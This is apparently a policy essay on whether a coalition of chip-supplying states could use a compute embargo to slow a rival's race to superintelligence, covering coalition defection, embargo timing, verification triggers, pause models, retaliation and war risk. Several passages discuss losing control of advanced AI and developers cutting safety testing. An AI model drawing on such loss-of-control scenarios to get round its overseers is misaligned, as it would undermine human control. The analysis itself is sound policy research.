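MIRI's plan starts with the United States and China, so outsiders could do little to undercut it. Getting the two rivals to agree would be difficult. Each would have to halt its work on superintelligence, gather its AI chips in registered data centres and let others check how they are used.

Members would deny chips to countries outside the agreement and ban their AI services. Without the ban, developers in those countries could save money on safety and take customers from companies that follow the rules. Poorer countries would get technical help and pay less of the cost. As a last resort, members could seize or disable the hardware of an outsider that came close to superintelligence.

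A member that wants to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its AI data centres and other assets useful for superintelligence, and would remain subject to enforcement afterwards. This removes much of the advantage of joining, learning from the others and then defecting. But the requirement depends on the departing state's cooperation, and the United States or China could probably refuse to hand over anything. MIRI also acknowledges that if members discover a secret project and doubt that they can stop it, those with their own chips may leave the agreement and join the race.

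MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how states can treat countries that pursue dangerous technology. The examples are not very reassuring, because North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions, and it was far poorer and more isolated than either AI superpower.

### Breaking a coalition one member at a time

A critic of the middle-power agreement objected that the United States could put pressure on members separately and offer better terms to whichever left first. Brookings expects that even a modest middle-power project might face licence conditions on advanced chips, tighter rules in cloud contracts and pressure through security ties from the United States. Japan's main project for AI in robotics, for instance, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips subject to American jurisdiction.

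The drafters' main answer to retaliation is to share its cost. If Washington imposed tariffs that cost one of ten members $20 billion, and the others compensated it until all ten bore an equal share, each would lose $2 billion. The targeted member would then have much less reason to leave. This would not work if Washington imposed losses of $20 billion on each of the ten, because no unharmed member would be left to compensate the others. But tariffs on ten economies would do much more harm to American importers and consumers than tariffs on one.

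One of the drafters conceded that the first version did not deal with this objection, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. In the five-country example, the penalty would have to exceed $35 billion a year, the difference between the $40 billion a member would gain by defecting and the $5 billion it would gain by staying. Penalties that large might discourage countries from joining. The remaining members would also have to impose them together while Washington was offering each of them a deal too.

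Some historical evidence suggests that allies can resist the United States together. In June 1982 President Reagan extended American export controls to European companies using American technology to make equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy all objected, and the British and French governments ordered companies to honour their contracts. Washington penalised several companies but withdrew the controls in November. However, the four governments were defending sales that their companies wanted to make, while members of an embargo would be asking their companies to give up sales.

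A coalition can provide money much more easily than military protection. Other members could compensate South Korea for lost exports, but they could not replace American troops there, and no group of middle powers could offer Taiwan a defence against China comparable to America's. South Korea and Taiwan are two of the governments whose refusal would affect American data centres soonest.

The drafter's last reply was that members must be deeply convinced of the danger, because those with weaker motives could easily be induced to leave. A government would not accept American favours in return for leaving if it thought American superintelligence would, at best, end its independence. That is probably true, but no major supplier state yet acts as though it believes the danger is that serious. After Washington cut off their access in June 2026, the Europeans asked to become trusted partners.

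## When to start an embargo and how to end it

Better evidence of the danger might persuade more suppliers to join an embargo, but a coalition that waits for it uses up time. An embargo can succeed only if it meets this condition:

time left > time to notice + time to agree + time to enforce + time for the cut to be felt

The time left is the time until the target has enough chips for a takeoff and so no longer needs new supplies. The table works through two hypothetical cases in which this is 24 months.

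| Step | Rules ready | 15 months of negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the danger | 3 months | 3 months |
| Agree to act | 1 month | 15 months |
| Enforce the cut | 1 month | 1 month |
| Target feels the cut | 4 months | 4 months |
| Total | 9 months | 23 months |
| Time to spare | 15 months | 1 month |

If Taiwan refused new orders, chips already in production would keep arriving for roughly four months. Fifteen months of negotiation is realistic, since in the Dutch case about that long passed between Washington's first request and the end of the extra shipments.

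Both coalitions meet the condition, but the second, which negotiates its rules at length, gains almost nothing. Suppose the target starts with 100 units of compute, and its stock grows 2.5-fold a year until the cut takes effect, then stays level. If the coalition has its rules ready, the stock stops at about 199 units, about a third of the 625 it would have reached in month 24. If the coalition has to negotiate them first, the stock stops at about 579. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, they would make up for the missing compute in about a year with rules ready, and in less than a month after a long negotiation. Algorithms might improve more slowly without new chips, which would lengthen both delays, but the target would probably also stockpile during the negotiations.

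The condition also rules out the slower cuts. If a ban on servicing lithography machines takes 18 months to reduce chip output, even the prepared coalition has only a month to spare. A ban on new machines would come too late.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) derives a similar condition for two countries that have agreed to pause AI development. If the country that is behind secretly resumes work, the leader must detect this and restart its own programme before the other catches up. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up if it resumes at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumes after a year, and 5.7 months after two years. The capability gap stays the same during the pause, but compute keeps growing, so secret research goes faster. A response that takes ten months is therefore quick enough at the start but too slow a year later.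 A coalition planning an embargo has the same problem if the target keeps buying chips.

### Why good evidence tends to come late

If the coalition acts early, it has to ask suppliers to give up billions of dollars in sales because of a forecast, which a reluctant government can easily find reasons to doubt. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. But they note that even superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, new supply chains and regulatory approval take time. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

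Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, illustrates how quickly the evidence can change. By the company's own rating, its model Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. If the share kept rising in a straight line, it would pass 50% in about February 2027. A coalition that wanted an agreement by then and needed 15 months to negotiate would have had to start in November 2025. Anthropic still put the share at less than 1% three months after that, so few governments would have given up sales on the evidence available when negotiations had to start.

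Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing on the rules before they agree on the danger. They could prepare the licences and the compensation for suppliers, set a trigger, and keep selling until the target met it. A government that doubted a takeoff was coming could sign too, because it would expect to lose nothing. But this works only if the members can tell when the target has met the trigger.

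### Possible triggers and who could check them

Chip counts are the easiest trigger to check, because the coalition's own companies make most of the chips. Smuggling makes the count less certain, as the wide range of estimates for China shows. Power use is a useful second measure, since large data centres and their cooling equipment are visible in satellite images. But the coalition can't use either measure to determine what the chips are doing, because a data centre running AI researchers looks much like one answering customers' questions.

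Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a developer could expand its compute so gradually that no single step prompts a rival to intervene. A fixed limit would prevent this, but nobody knows how many chips are enough for a takeoff, so any limit would be partly arbitrary.

Benchmark results measure capability more directly, but they can stop being informative just when a coalition needs them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research from its code and data. Models went from about 20% success in 2024 to saturating the test 15 months later. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview handled tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what it could measure. A developer could also keep its best model for internal use, where outsiders cannot test it.

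The share of research done by AI is the measure closest to what the coalition wants to know. Anthropic's index tracks it on a scale devised by Epoch AI. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, and at level 4 it does most of the task while a person supervises. Of the measured work, 26% is at level 4, more than 90% is at level 3 or above, and none is at level 5, which is full autonomy. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's main internal platform in August.

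In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

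An outside state could verify very little of this without on-site inspectors or spies, because Anthropic compiled its index from internal records, including Slack messages. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that the company thinks any leading developer could produce the same index, with a third party to validate it. But Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that developers have no standard method, and that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

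Company ratings would become less reliable if a high score could trigger an embargo. A manager could lower a project from level 4 to level 3 by having someone approve each step. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an earlier Anthropic report, notes how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from staff surveys. It also criticises the report for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before full automation. A coalition that waited for level 5 would therefore probably act too late.

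It might be more practical to start the embargo if the target's stock of chips passed an agreed level and the target refused to let inspectors see how it used them. Coalition members would not have to prove that a takeoff was near, and a target that was not near one could avoid the embargo by allowing inspections. It might still refuse them to protect military or commercial secrets.

### The argument about observability

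In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold criticised Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme for deterrence by sabotage, arguing that states would miss a rival's progress. He argued that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress because it can also come from new algorithms or more efficient use of data. DeepSeek's R1, for example, surprised senior American officials. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow, and the work is spread across many laboratories. Spying on a rival's progress is also hard to distinguish from stealing its secrets, so it could make the conflict worse.

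Arnold expects both false alarms and missed warnings. Washington might see chips meant for a Chinese national cloud service as a bid for superintelligence, or it might miss an important new model architecture. He thinks China can see American progress more easily than the United States can see Chinese progress, because American laboratories have lax security, although Chinese companies reveal a good deal through their open models. If he is right, a coalition against the United States might have better evidence than one against China.

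Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, whether or not states threaten sabotage. They add that most projections allow months to years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, enough time for rivals to intervene. Inspections of data centres and checks on the location of chips could improve visibility. Delaney agrees that a takeoff would probably be slow enough to notice, since a sudden jump would be surprising after fairly steady progress.

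These replies are more convincing for sabotage than for an embargo. A few months may be enough for a cyberattack, but the prepared coalition in the example needs nine months for an embargo. An embargo also restricts only chips. Outsiders can track these fairly well, but how many the developer needs depends on its algorithms, which are much harder to observe.

The two sides also disagree about how precise a threat has to be. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that deterrence requires a clearly communicated red line. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that ambiguity can deter too, since no rival has taken down the American power grid even though the United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response. Ambiguity suits a single government, which can decide for itself when to act, but coalition members have to know when to stop selling. They probably need a precise rule among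 themselves, even if they don't reveal it to the target.

### False alarms and missed alarms

The table gives illustrative harms to the coalition, in arbitrary units. An embargo does 10 units of harm whether or not the coalition needed it. If the target is close to a takeoff, the embargo reduces the expected harm from 100 to 60.

| Decision | Target is not close | Target is close |
|---|---|---|
| Impose the embargo | 10 | 70 |
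| Wait | 0 | 100 |

If p is the probability that the target is close, the expected loss is 10 + 60p with an embargo and 100p with waiting. The embargo is better when p is above 25%, which is the loss it causes (10) divided by the harm it prevents if the target is close (40). If the coalition waits until the target's installed base is nearly sufficient, the embargo might prevent only 15 units of harm, and p would have to exceed 67%. So the coalition needs stronger evidence the longer it waits, and the evidence may not improve fast enough.

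Even a fairly good trigger would often give false alarms. Suppose the target has a 10% chance of being close, and the trigger goes off in 80% of cases where it is close and 20% of cases where it is not. After an alarm, the probability that the target is close is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. By the figures in the table, the coalition should act, although more than two-thirds of such alarms are false. The coalition might not survive many false alarms, because suppliers would lose sales each time and become less willing to believe the next warning.

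It would help to have a milder response to weak evidence, such as a cap on chip purchases, so that the coalition could keep the full embargo for stronger evidence. Suppose the cap does 2 units of harm, and prevents 15 if the coalition's suspicion is correct. It would then be worth imposing whenever the suspicion is more than 13% likely to be correct.

The result depends heavily on how much harm a false alarm does. Arnold worries about mistaken sabotage, which could start a war over an ordinary data centre. A coalition can lift a mistaken embargo, though it cannot undo the target's investment in its own chip industry. If the target's retaliation raised the harm from the embargo from 10 to 30, the threshold in the early case would rise from 25% to 75%.

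### What the delay is meant to buy

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence would probably slow AI only temporarily, because hardware and algorithms keep improving, but would give researchers more time to solve technical safety problems. An embargo has the same limitation, so the coalition needs a plan for using the time it gains.

It is very uncertain how much an extra year would improve safety. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. In his main scenario, he assumes that a 12-month pause at the start of a takeoff lowers that risk from 75% to 40%. He bases this assumption on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. An embargo would probably improve safety less than a pause of the same length, because the target would keep developing more capable systems.

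An embargoed developer might also be tempted to shift compute from safety work to other research, but even shifting all of it would barely offset the missing chips. Safety received about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026.

Gan's agreement model suggests that a coalition with a weak research programme would find it difficult to use an embargo to catch up. In his scenario, the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries, and at equal capability its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's. It can overtake only if the leader's research compute falls below about 2% of its normal level. In the earlier worked example, two years of embargo still left the target with about a fifth of the compute it would otherwise have had, and it could also move compute from customers to research.

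A coalition that is already ahead may want to preserve its lead. In the same scenario, the follower needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough equivalent of hardware controls, adds 1.3 months. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader adds 2.9 months. If copying matters as much as Gan assumes, better security for models and research methods would preserve the lead longer than a chip embargo would.

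### Terms for lifting the embargo

If the coalition uses the delay to negotiate, it has to say what would end the embargo. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan uses as his example, includes possible terms. Under this plan, the United States and China would declare their compute, let inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and train new models only in audited clusters. Coalition members could offer to resume supplies to a target that accepted these terms, and could accept the same inspections.

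Such an agreement might not last long. In Gan's model, two countries keep to a pause only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each of them less than it gains from cooperating. In the baseline example, this condition holds until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it makes any agreement impossible. If both sides also commit to the same safety research, which makes cooperation more valuable, the baseline agreement lasts until month 25.5.

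These dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration, but the rate of compute growth matters when a coalition lifts an embargo. If compute doubles every three months instead of every six, the baseline agreement lasts only until month 10.9. A coalition that lifted all restrictions at once could therefore weaken the agreement it had just reached. It could instead make supplies depend on regular reviews and tighten inspections as the target's stock of compute grew.

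The coalition should probably restore rented compute first, because it can withdraw access again if the target breaks the agreement. The target would prefer chips, and would probably want some before it admitted inspectors. The coalition could send chips in small shipments, each in return for inspectors' access to another group of data centres.

### Whether released compute causes a jump

A compute overhang is a stock of chips that developers are not using for AI research but could suddenly switch to it. Overhangs are a common objection to pauses because a developer that keeps buying chips while it waits might advance very quickly afterwards. Gan's pacing model gives exact conditions under which a pause lowers the risk of catastrophe.

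The model distinguishes the danger of running a system of a given capability, which builds up every month, from the danger of each step to a more capable one. If development after the pause continues exactly as it would have done before, the pause lowers risk when

m × A > w

Here m is the safety knowledge gained per month of pause, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of keeping the current system running. At the start of Gan's 18-month scenario, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so a month of pause is well worth taking. At the usual level of safety research, pausing stops being worthwhile at month 15.9, when the current system is already dangerous and development is nearly complete.

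If compute keeps growing, the developer moves faster after the pause. Gan isolates this effect by assuming that safety research achieves nothing. The change in total hazard is then

ΔH = δ × h(F\*) − ∫ h(F) × t₀′(F) × C / (e^(γt₀(F)) + C) dF

The integral runs from F\*, the capability at which the developer pauses, to the end of the takeoff. The pause lasts δ months, and h(F) is the monthly hazard of running a system of capability F. Without a pause, the developer would reach F at date t₀(F) and spend time t₀′(F) on each unit of capability. Research capacity grows at rate γ, and C is the capacity the developer forgoes by pausing. The first term is the danger added during the pause, and the second is the danger avoided by spending less time at each later level. The pause reduces risk if the second term is larger.

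For a 12-month pause at the start, the terms are 0.028 and 0.201, and the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk. So in this model an overhang can make an early pause safer. But Gan assumes that moving twice as fast only doubles the monthly danger from new capabilities. If the danger rises more steeply, a fast catch-up could make the pause harmful, as critics of pauses fear.

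An embargo reverses much of this. The target continues its research but has fewer chips, so it spends longer at each level of capability. The closest case in Gan's model is a limit on research compute that lengthens the takeoff from 18 to 30 months. If safety research achieves nothing, the limit raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. An embargo lowers the risk only if people learn enough about safety during the extra months.

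The target could still speed up suddenly when the embargo ended. In the earlier worked example, it had 119 units of compute after two years instead of 625. If it got all the missing chips at once, its research would go about 2.3 times as fast, because in Gan's model quadrupling research compute doubles the pace. The research could go faster still if scarcity had led the target to better algorithms. Installing the chips would take some months, but less time if the target had kept building data centres during the embargo.

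The number of unsold chips that would build up during an embargo depends on the target. If China were embargoed, American and other customers would probably buy most of the chips it could not. No other buyer could easily replace the United States, so an embargo against it would leave manufacturers with unsold chips or idle factories. Large stocks can also build up near a smaller buyer. Roughly 600,000 H200s were reportedly held in Hong Kong in November 2026, enough to add about 30% to China's estimated stock at the end of 2025.

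The coalition could limit the jump by releasing chips gradually. If it held the target to its old growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, the target would take about 1.8 years to grow from 119 units to 625. The members would have to enforce that limit after sales resumed, when each could earn more by selling more than its share.

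## How the target might respond, including by war

The calculations so far mostly assume that the target puts up with the embargo until the coalition lifts it. It might instead retaliate, rush its AI programme or attack. Its choice will depend on how much the shortage hurts and on what it fears the coalition will do with its own AI.

### Absorbing the cost

The mildest response is to accept the loss. Tom Davidson explains in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) why a country that leads in AI might accept even a very large loss. He asks whether such a country could stop trading with others and still end up producing nearly all the world's output. Much of his reasoning also applies if the others stop trading with it.

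He starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI and robots that can do both mental and physical work. A country with AGI can turn output into more labour, which produces more output, so a larger economy grows faster. In the simplest version, an economy of initial size Y₀ follows the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where k sets the pace. Suppose one economy has size 60, the other has size 40, and k is 0.001 a year. They start out growing at 6% and 4% a year. After 15 years their sizes are 600 and 100, so the larger one's share has risen from 60% to 86%. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

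Among other conditions, the leader needs more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter, though Davidson thinks AI could plausibly raise this above half. The United States and its allies together already have more than half, but many of those allies would be on the other side in an embargo by middle powers.

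The leader must also accept a temporary loss. Davidson's example is a break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third. An economy would recover in about 19 months if it doubled every year, or in about seven weeks if it doubled every month. A government might consider that loss small compared with permanent dominance.

A compute embargo is less favourable to the target than this example, because it is meant to hurt the target more than the coalition. If a country with 60% of world output lost more than a third of its output while the others lost nothing, it would no longer have the larger economy. Growth is also slow before a takeoff, and the embargo withholds the chips that might start one. A target whose takeoff has already begun therefore has a much stronger argument for accepting the loss.

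Davidson considers technological diffusion the main objection to his argument. Countries behind the leader can copy its inventions, and American AI companies would compete to sell their services to foreign factories. Washington would have to block many profitable sales to prevent this. Davidson doubts it would do so, partly because excluding other democracies would conflict with American values. An embargo by those democracies could weaken that restraint, since Washington could more easily justify withholding AI from countries that had refused to sell chips to the United States.

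A company would find it harder to absorb the cost, unless it already had a monopoly on the best AI. In Davidson's toy example, such a company starts with $1 trillion of physical capital that doubles every month. After nine months it has $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. With a doubling time of one year, his original estimate for just after AGI, the same growth takes nine years.

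A target that endures the embargo can also draw on its stockpiles and develop substitutes, as China has done since 2022. If its leaders expect these to be enough, they have little reason to try anything more dangerous.

### Retaliating in trade

China has used its control of critical minerals to retaliate against American chip controls. In December 2024, a day after Washington extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chipmakers and arms manufacturers both use these materials. In April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and heat-resistant coatings. One of the seven, yttrium, protects the blades of gas turbines and the inside of some chipmaking machines, so a shortage could eventually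 affect data centres too.

In late September 2025, Washington issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. Beijing responded in October with its most forceful step, which Bloomberg Government's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025) describes as controls on products containing even traces of certain rare earths. Jones Day (2025), an American law firm, notes that these controls applied outside China and included an ownership rule similar to Washington's. China would also have reviewed exports for the most advanced chips case by case. A Dutch or Taiwanese manufacturer could have needed Beijing's permission to sell to an American customer, much as ASML needs Washington's permission to sell to a Chinese one.

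Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, then met Xi in South Korea at the end of October. According to Fortune (2025), China agreed to pause the new controls, and the United States agreed in return to roll back the expanded curbs on Chinese companies. The pause was due to last until 10 November 2026. Mining Technology (2026) reports that the licensing system from April 2025 remained in force throughout.

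Retaliation helped China get a new American rule suspended within about six weeks. It did not get the older limits on chips and chipmaking equipment removed. Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China a month later, but Nvidia had also lobbied for them, so it is hard to tell how much China's restrictions on minerals contributed.

On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension of new rare-earth controls, which was due to end, to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The United States extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule to the same date, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of 24% additional tariff on US imports* (2026). The two governments had agreed on the extension in September. American officials were still dissatisfied, and a few days before the extension the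 US trade representative had pressed China to take "concrete actions" on its rare-earth commitments, according to The Business Times' *China extends pause on 24% US tariffs to January, keeps 10% rate* (2026).

A week later Washington issued the remote-access rule. Beijing still extended the pause on its minerals export ban, though the rule gave it an obvious reason to let the pause expire. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony will remain suspended until 27 January 2027. The day after Beijing announced the extension, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods.

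China's restraint in November suggests that it doesn't retaliate against every restriction on compute. It may have valued the trade truce more than rented chips, or been saving its response for the January negotiations. A full embargo would take away much more, so that restraint is weak evidence of how China would respond to one.

China could resume the controls quickly, and its customers are not ready. Mining Technology cites an analysis from six months into the pause, which found that supply remained concentrated in China from mining to manufacturing. In S&P Global (2026), Henry Sanderson of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, inferred from the wording of a White House fact sheet that China would keep its licensing system. Licences let Beijing reduce supplies to one country or company without announcing a ban.

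The United States could retaliate with tariffs, for example, or by cutting off access to dollar payments and to the software and AI services on which other countries depend. When it cut off foreign users of Anthropic's best models in June 2026, the order took effect within hours. A chip embargo would take months to slow American data centres, so the retaliation would probably harm the coalition first.

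### Nexperia and the weakest member

The dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia shows that retaliation can work quickly and can divide a coalition. Nexperia is based in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, and belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. It makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in large numbers. The United States blacklisted Wingtech in December 2024, so the Affiliates Rule would have extended the restrictions to Nexperia.

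On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia. It said the company's Chinese chief executive was mismanaging it and might move its technology and production out of Europe. A Dutch court suspended him a week later. Court documents showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that he would probably have to leave for Nexperia to get an exemption, though the Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

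China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories on 4 October. The company made most of its silicon wafers in Europe but packaged about 70% of its chips in China, so carmakers soon ran short of chips. Honda stopped production at a Mexican plant on 28 October. China began to allow exports for civilian use after the meeting between Trump and Xi, and the Dutch government suspended its own order on 19 November.

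A compute embargo could provoke similar retaliation against an unrelated industry. The missing chips cost very little, but a car factory cannot finish its cars without them. The government that imposes the embargo may face angry carmakers at home within a month, long before it can tell whether the embargo is working. The target can also offer exemptions to individual companies, or to any member that leaves the coalition.

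The Dutch government's decision had provoked the export ban, but Washington and Beijing largely settled it between themselves. A smaller coalition member could reasonably fear that it might suffer the target's retaliation and then see its strongest partner make a deal with the target that puts the partner's own interests first.

### Hurrying the programme and cutting safety work

The target might try to reach advanced AI before its chip shortage becomes severe, instead of putting pressure on the coalition. As described earlier, cutting safety research would free up little compute, but skipping tests could save a lot of time. Suppose a developer normally tests each new model for two months before using it in its own research, and expects to build six generations of models. Without the tests, it would finish a year sooner, which would nearly make up for the 1.2-year delay in research compute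 in the earlier worked example.

Rendall and colleagues argue that racing makes such shortcuts more likely, because unsafe AI is faster and easier to build than safe AI. They also expect races to make developers more secretive, so outsiders would find it harder to notice shortcuts. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that governments afraid of losing the race might accept a risk of more than 10% of losing control of their AI. By comparison, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

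*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example of how a government might come to accept the risk of losing control of a superintelligence. The government believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that its rival will build one, which it considers just as bad, so it goes ahead. It would have held back if it had put the rival's chance at 5%. An embargo can raise the target's estimate of its rival's chance by convincing it that the coalition is trying to build superintelligence first.

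Katzke and Futerman nevertheless think states can avoid a race. They describe it as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. If q is the probability that the other side holds back, holding back yields 10q on average and racing yields 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better when q is above one-ninth, so a side needs only a little trust in the other to prefer it.

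The target has hardly any reason to trust a coalition that imposes an embargo while continuing its own development. It would have much more reason if the coalition accepted the same inspections and limits it demands of the target. The values of 10 and 2 are only illustrative, and a government that greatly valued being the sole winner would need far more trust.

An embargo might also make the coalition less hasty. Rendall and colleagues discuss Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that a healthy lead lets the leader spend extra time on safety. They doubt that the United States would use a lead this way, since the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. They also see little sign that China is racing towards superintelligence, but think it might start if it became convinced a race was under way. An embargo would give China fairly convincing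 evidence of a race.

### Seizing supplies

The target could take over chips and factories within its reach that belong to coalition companies, and it would not need force for those on its own territory. China already has jurisdiction over the H200s held in Hong Kong, and it could seize the South Korean company SK hynix's memory factory in Wuxi. The United States could take over TSMC's factory in Arizona and the San Diego plant that makes ASML's light sources.

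Seized chips would be useful at once. A seized factory for advanced chips would be less useful because it would need foreign spare parts, chemicals and engineers, so it might run for some months and then deteriorate. The Nexperia dispute showed a similar dependence. The Dutch government controlled the headquarters, but the packaging factories in China stopped taking orders from it. The Dutch side then stopped sending them wafers, and neither half could easily do without the other.

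Seizing supplies abroad would mean war. Taiwan's chip factories are the most obvious thing to seize, but they would be very hard to capture in working order. Fighting or a power cut could ruin delicate machines, and staff could disable them or leave. The coalition would also stop sending the materials the factories need. A target that invaded Taiwan mainly to get AI chips would probably not get the supply it wanted, though its rivals would lose those chips too.

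### Why a successful embargo could lead to war

War destroys things that both sides value, so they should usually be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why they may fail. One reason is the commitment problem, in which a state about to become stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war in this way even when each side knows exactly how strong the other is.

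In a simple example, a prize is worth 1 in each of two periods. The target can fight at the start, and the winner keeps the prize in both periods. War reduces the target's payoff by 0.2. If the target's chance of winning is 0.8, its expected payoff from fighting at the start is 2 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4.

Suppose an embargo will reduce the target's chance of winning to 0.2 by the second period. To keep the peace, the coalition can offer the target the whole first prize, worth 1. By the second period, fighting would be worth only 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 to the target, so the coalition would no longer have to offer it anything, and the target could not enforce an earlier promise to share the second prize. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to the target, and it fights because war now is worth more.

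If the target's chance falls only to 0.7, fighting in the second period would be worth 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The coalition would have to offer at least that much, so peace can be worth 1.5 and both sides can avoid war. The table adds two cases.

| Chance of winning now | Chance later | Cost of war | Value of fighting now | Most the target can expect from peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
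| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The coalition can offer the target enough to keep the peace if the target has only an even chance of winning now, or if the harm to the target from war is 1.0 instead of 0.2. Nuclear weapons make war extremely destructive for both sides, which is the main reason to expect an embargoed superpower not to attack. But peace in these cases depends on a generous offer from the coalition. In the third row, the target fights if offered less than 0.8 of the first prize.

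If the coalition does nothing, the same calculation can apply to it. Suppose the target is close to a takeoff that will reduce the coalition's chance of winning a war from 0.8 to 0.2. The coalition is then the declining side and has the incentive to attack. An embargo that keeps its chance of winning from falling below 0.7 removes this incentive. The target's chance then rises from 0.2 to only 0.3 instead of 0.8, so the target loses an expected gain but doesn't become weaker than it is today.

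An embargo is therefore least likely to cause a war if it keeps the balance of power roughly where it is. It becomes more dangerous if the coalition uses the time to build a decisive advantage, because the target must then expect its power to decline steeply. This is another reason why a coalition that wants to keep a lead faces more danger than one that also restrains itself. However, the target would have to guess how the balance was changing, and it might see a decline that the coalition had not intended.

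### The oil embargo on Japan

The best-known case of an embargo followed by an attack is the 1941 cut in Japan's oil supplies. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and the United States gradually increased its economic pressure on Japan.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 1940 | The United States requires export licences for aviation fuel and the best scrap metal |
| September 1940 | Japan enters northern Indochina; the United States bans exports of scrap iron and steel to Japan |
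| 2 July 1941 | Japan's leaders decide to advance south even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States |
| 26 July 1941 | As Japan occupies southern Indochina, the United States freezes Japanese assets; Britain and the Dutch East Indies soon follow |
| August 1941 | American oil shipments to Japan end |
| 6 September 1941 | Japan's leaders give diplomacy until early October |
| 5 November 1941 | They agree to go to war unless talks succeed by the end of the month |
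| 7 December 1941 | Japan attacks Pearl Harbor |

Japan got about 80% of its oil from the United States and much of the rest from the Dutch East Indies. At the end of July the head of the naval staff, Osami Nagano, told the emperor that oil stocks would last two years, or 18 months in a war. In October he warned other leaders that the navy was burning 400 tons of oil an hour. Japan attacked about four and a half months after the freeze, when it still had most of its stocks. It invaded the Dutch East Indies to seize the oil fields and attacked Pearl Harbor partly to stop the American fleet from interfering.

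Historians disagree about how far the 1941 oil embargo on Japan caused the war. Herbert Feis, in *The Road to Pearl Harbor* (1950), describes the falling oil stocks as a deadline that forced Japan's leaders to decide. Edward Miller's *Bankrupting the Enemy* (2007) gives more weight to the financial freeze, which left Japan unable to pay for oil or much else. Eri Hotta, in *Japan 1941* (2013), puts more responsibility on Japan's leaders, many of whom doubted they could win but would not accept the humiliation of backing down.

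The dates support parts of each account. Japan's leaders had accepted the risk of war before the freeze, so the embargo did not create their plans for expansion. But they set deadlines soon after the freeze, and the falling stocks were a central argument for not waiting. The embargo probably made war in 1941 much more likely and determined when it came. Japan could still have avoided war by making large concessions, including withdrawing troops from China.

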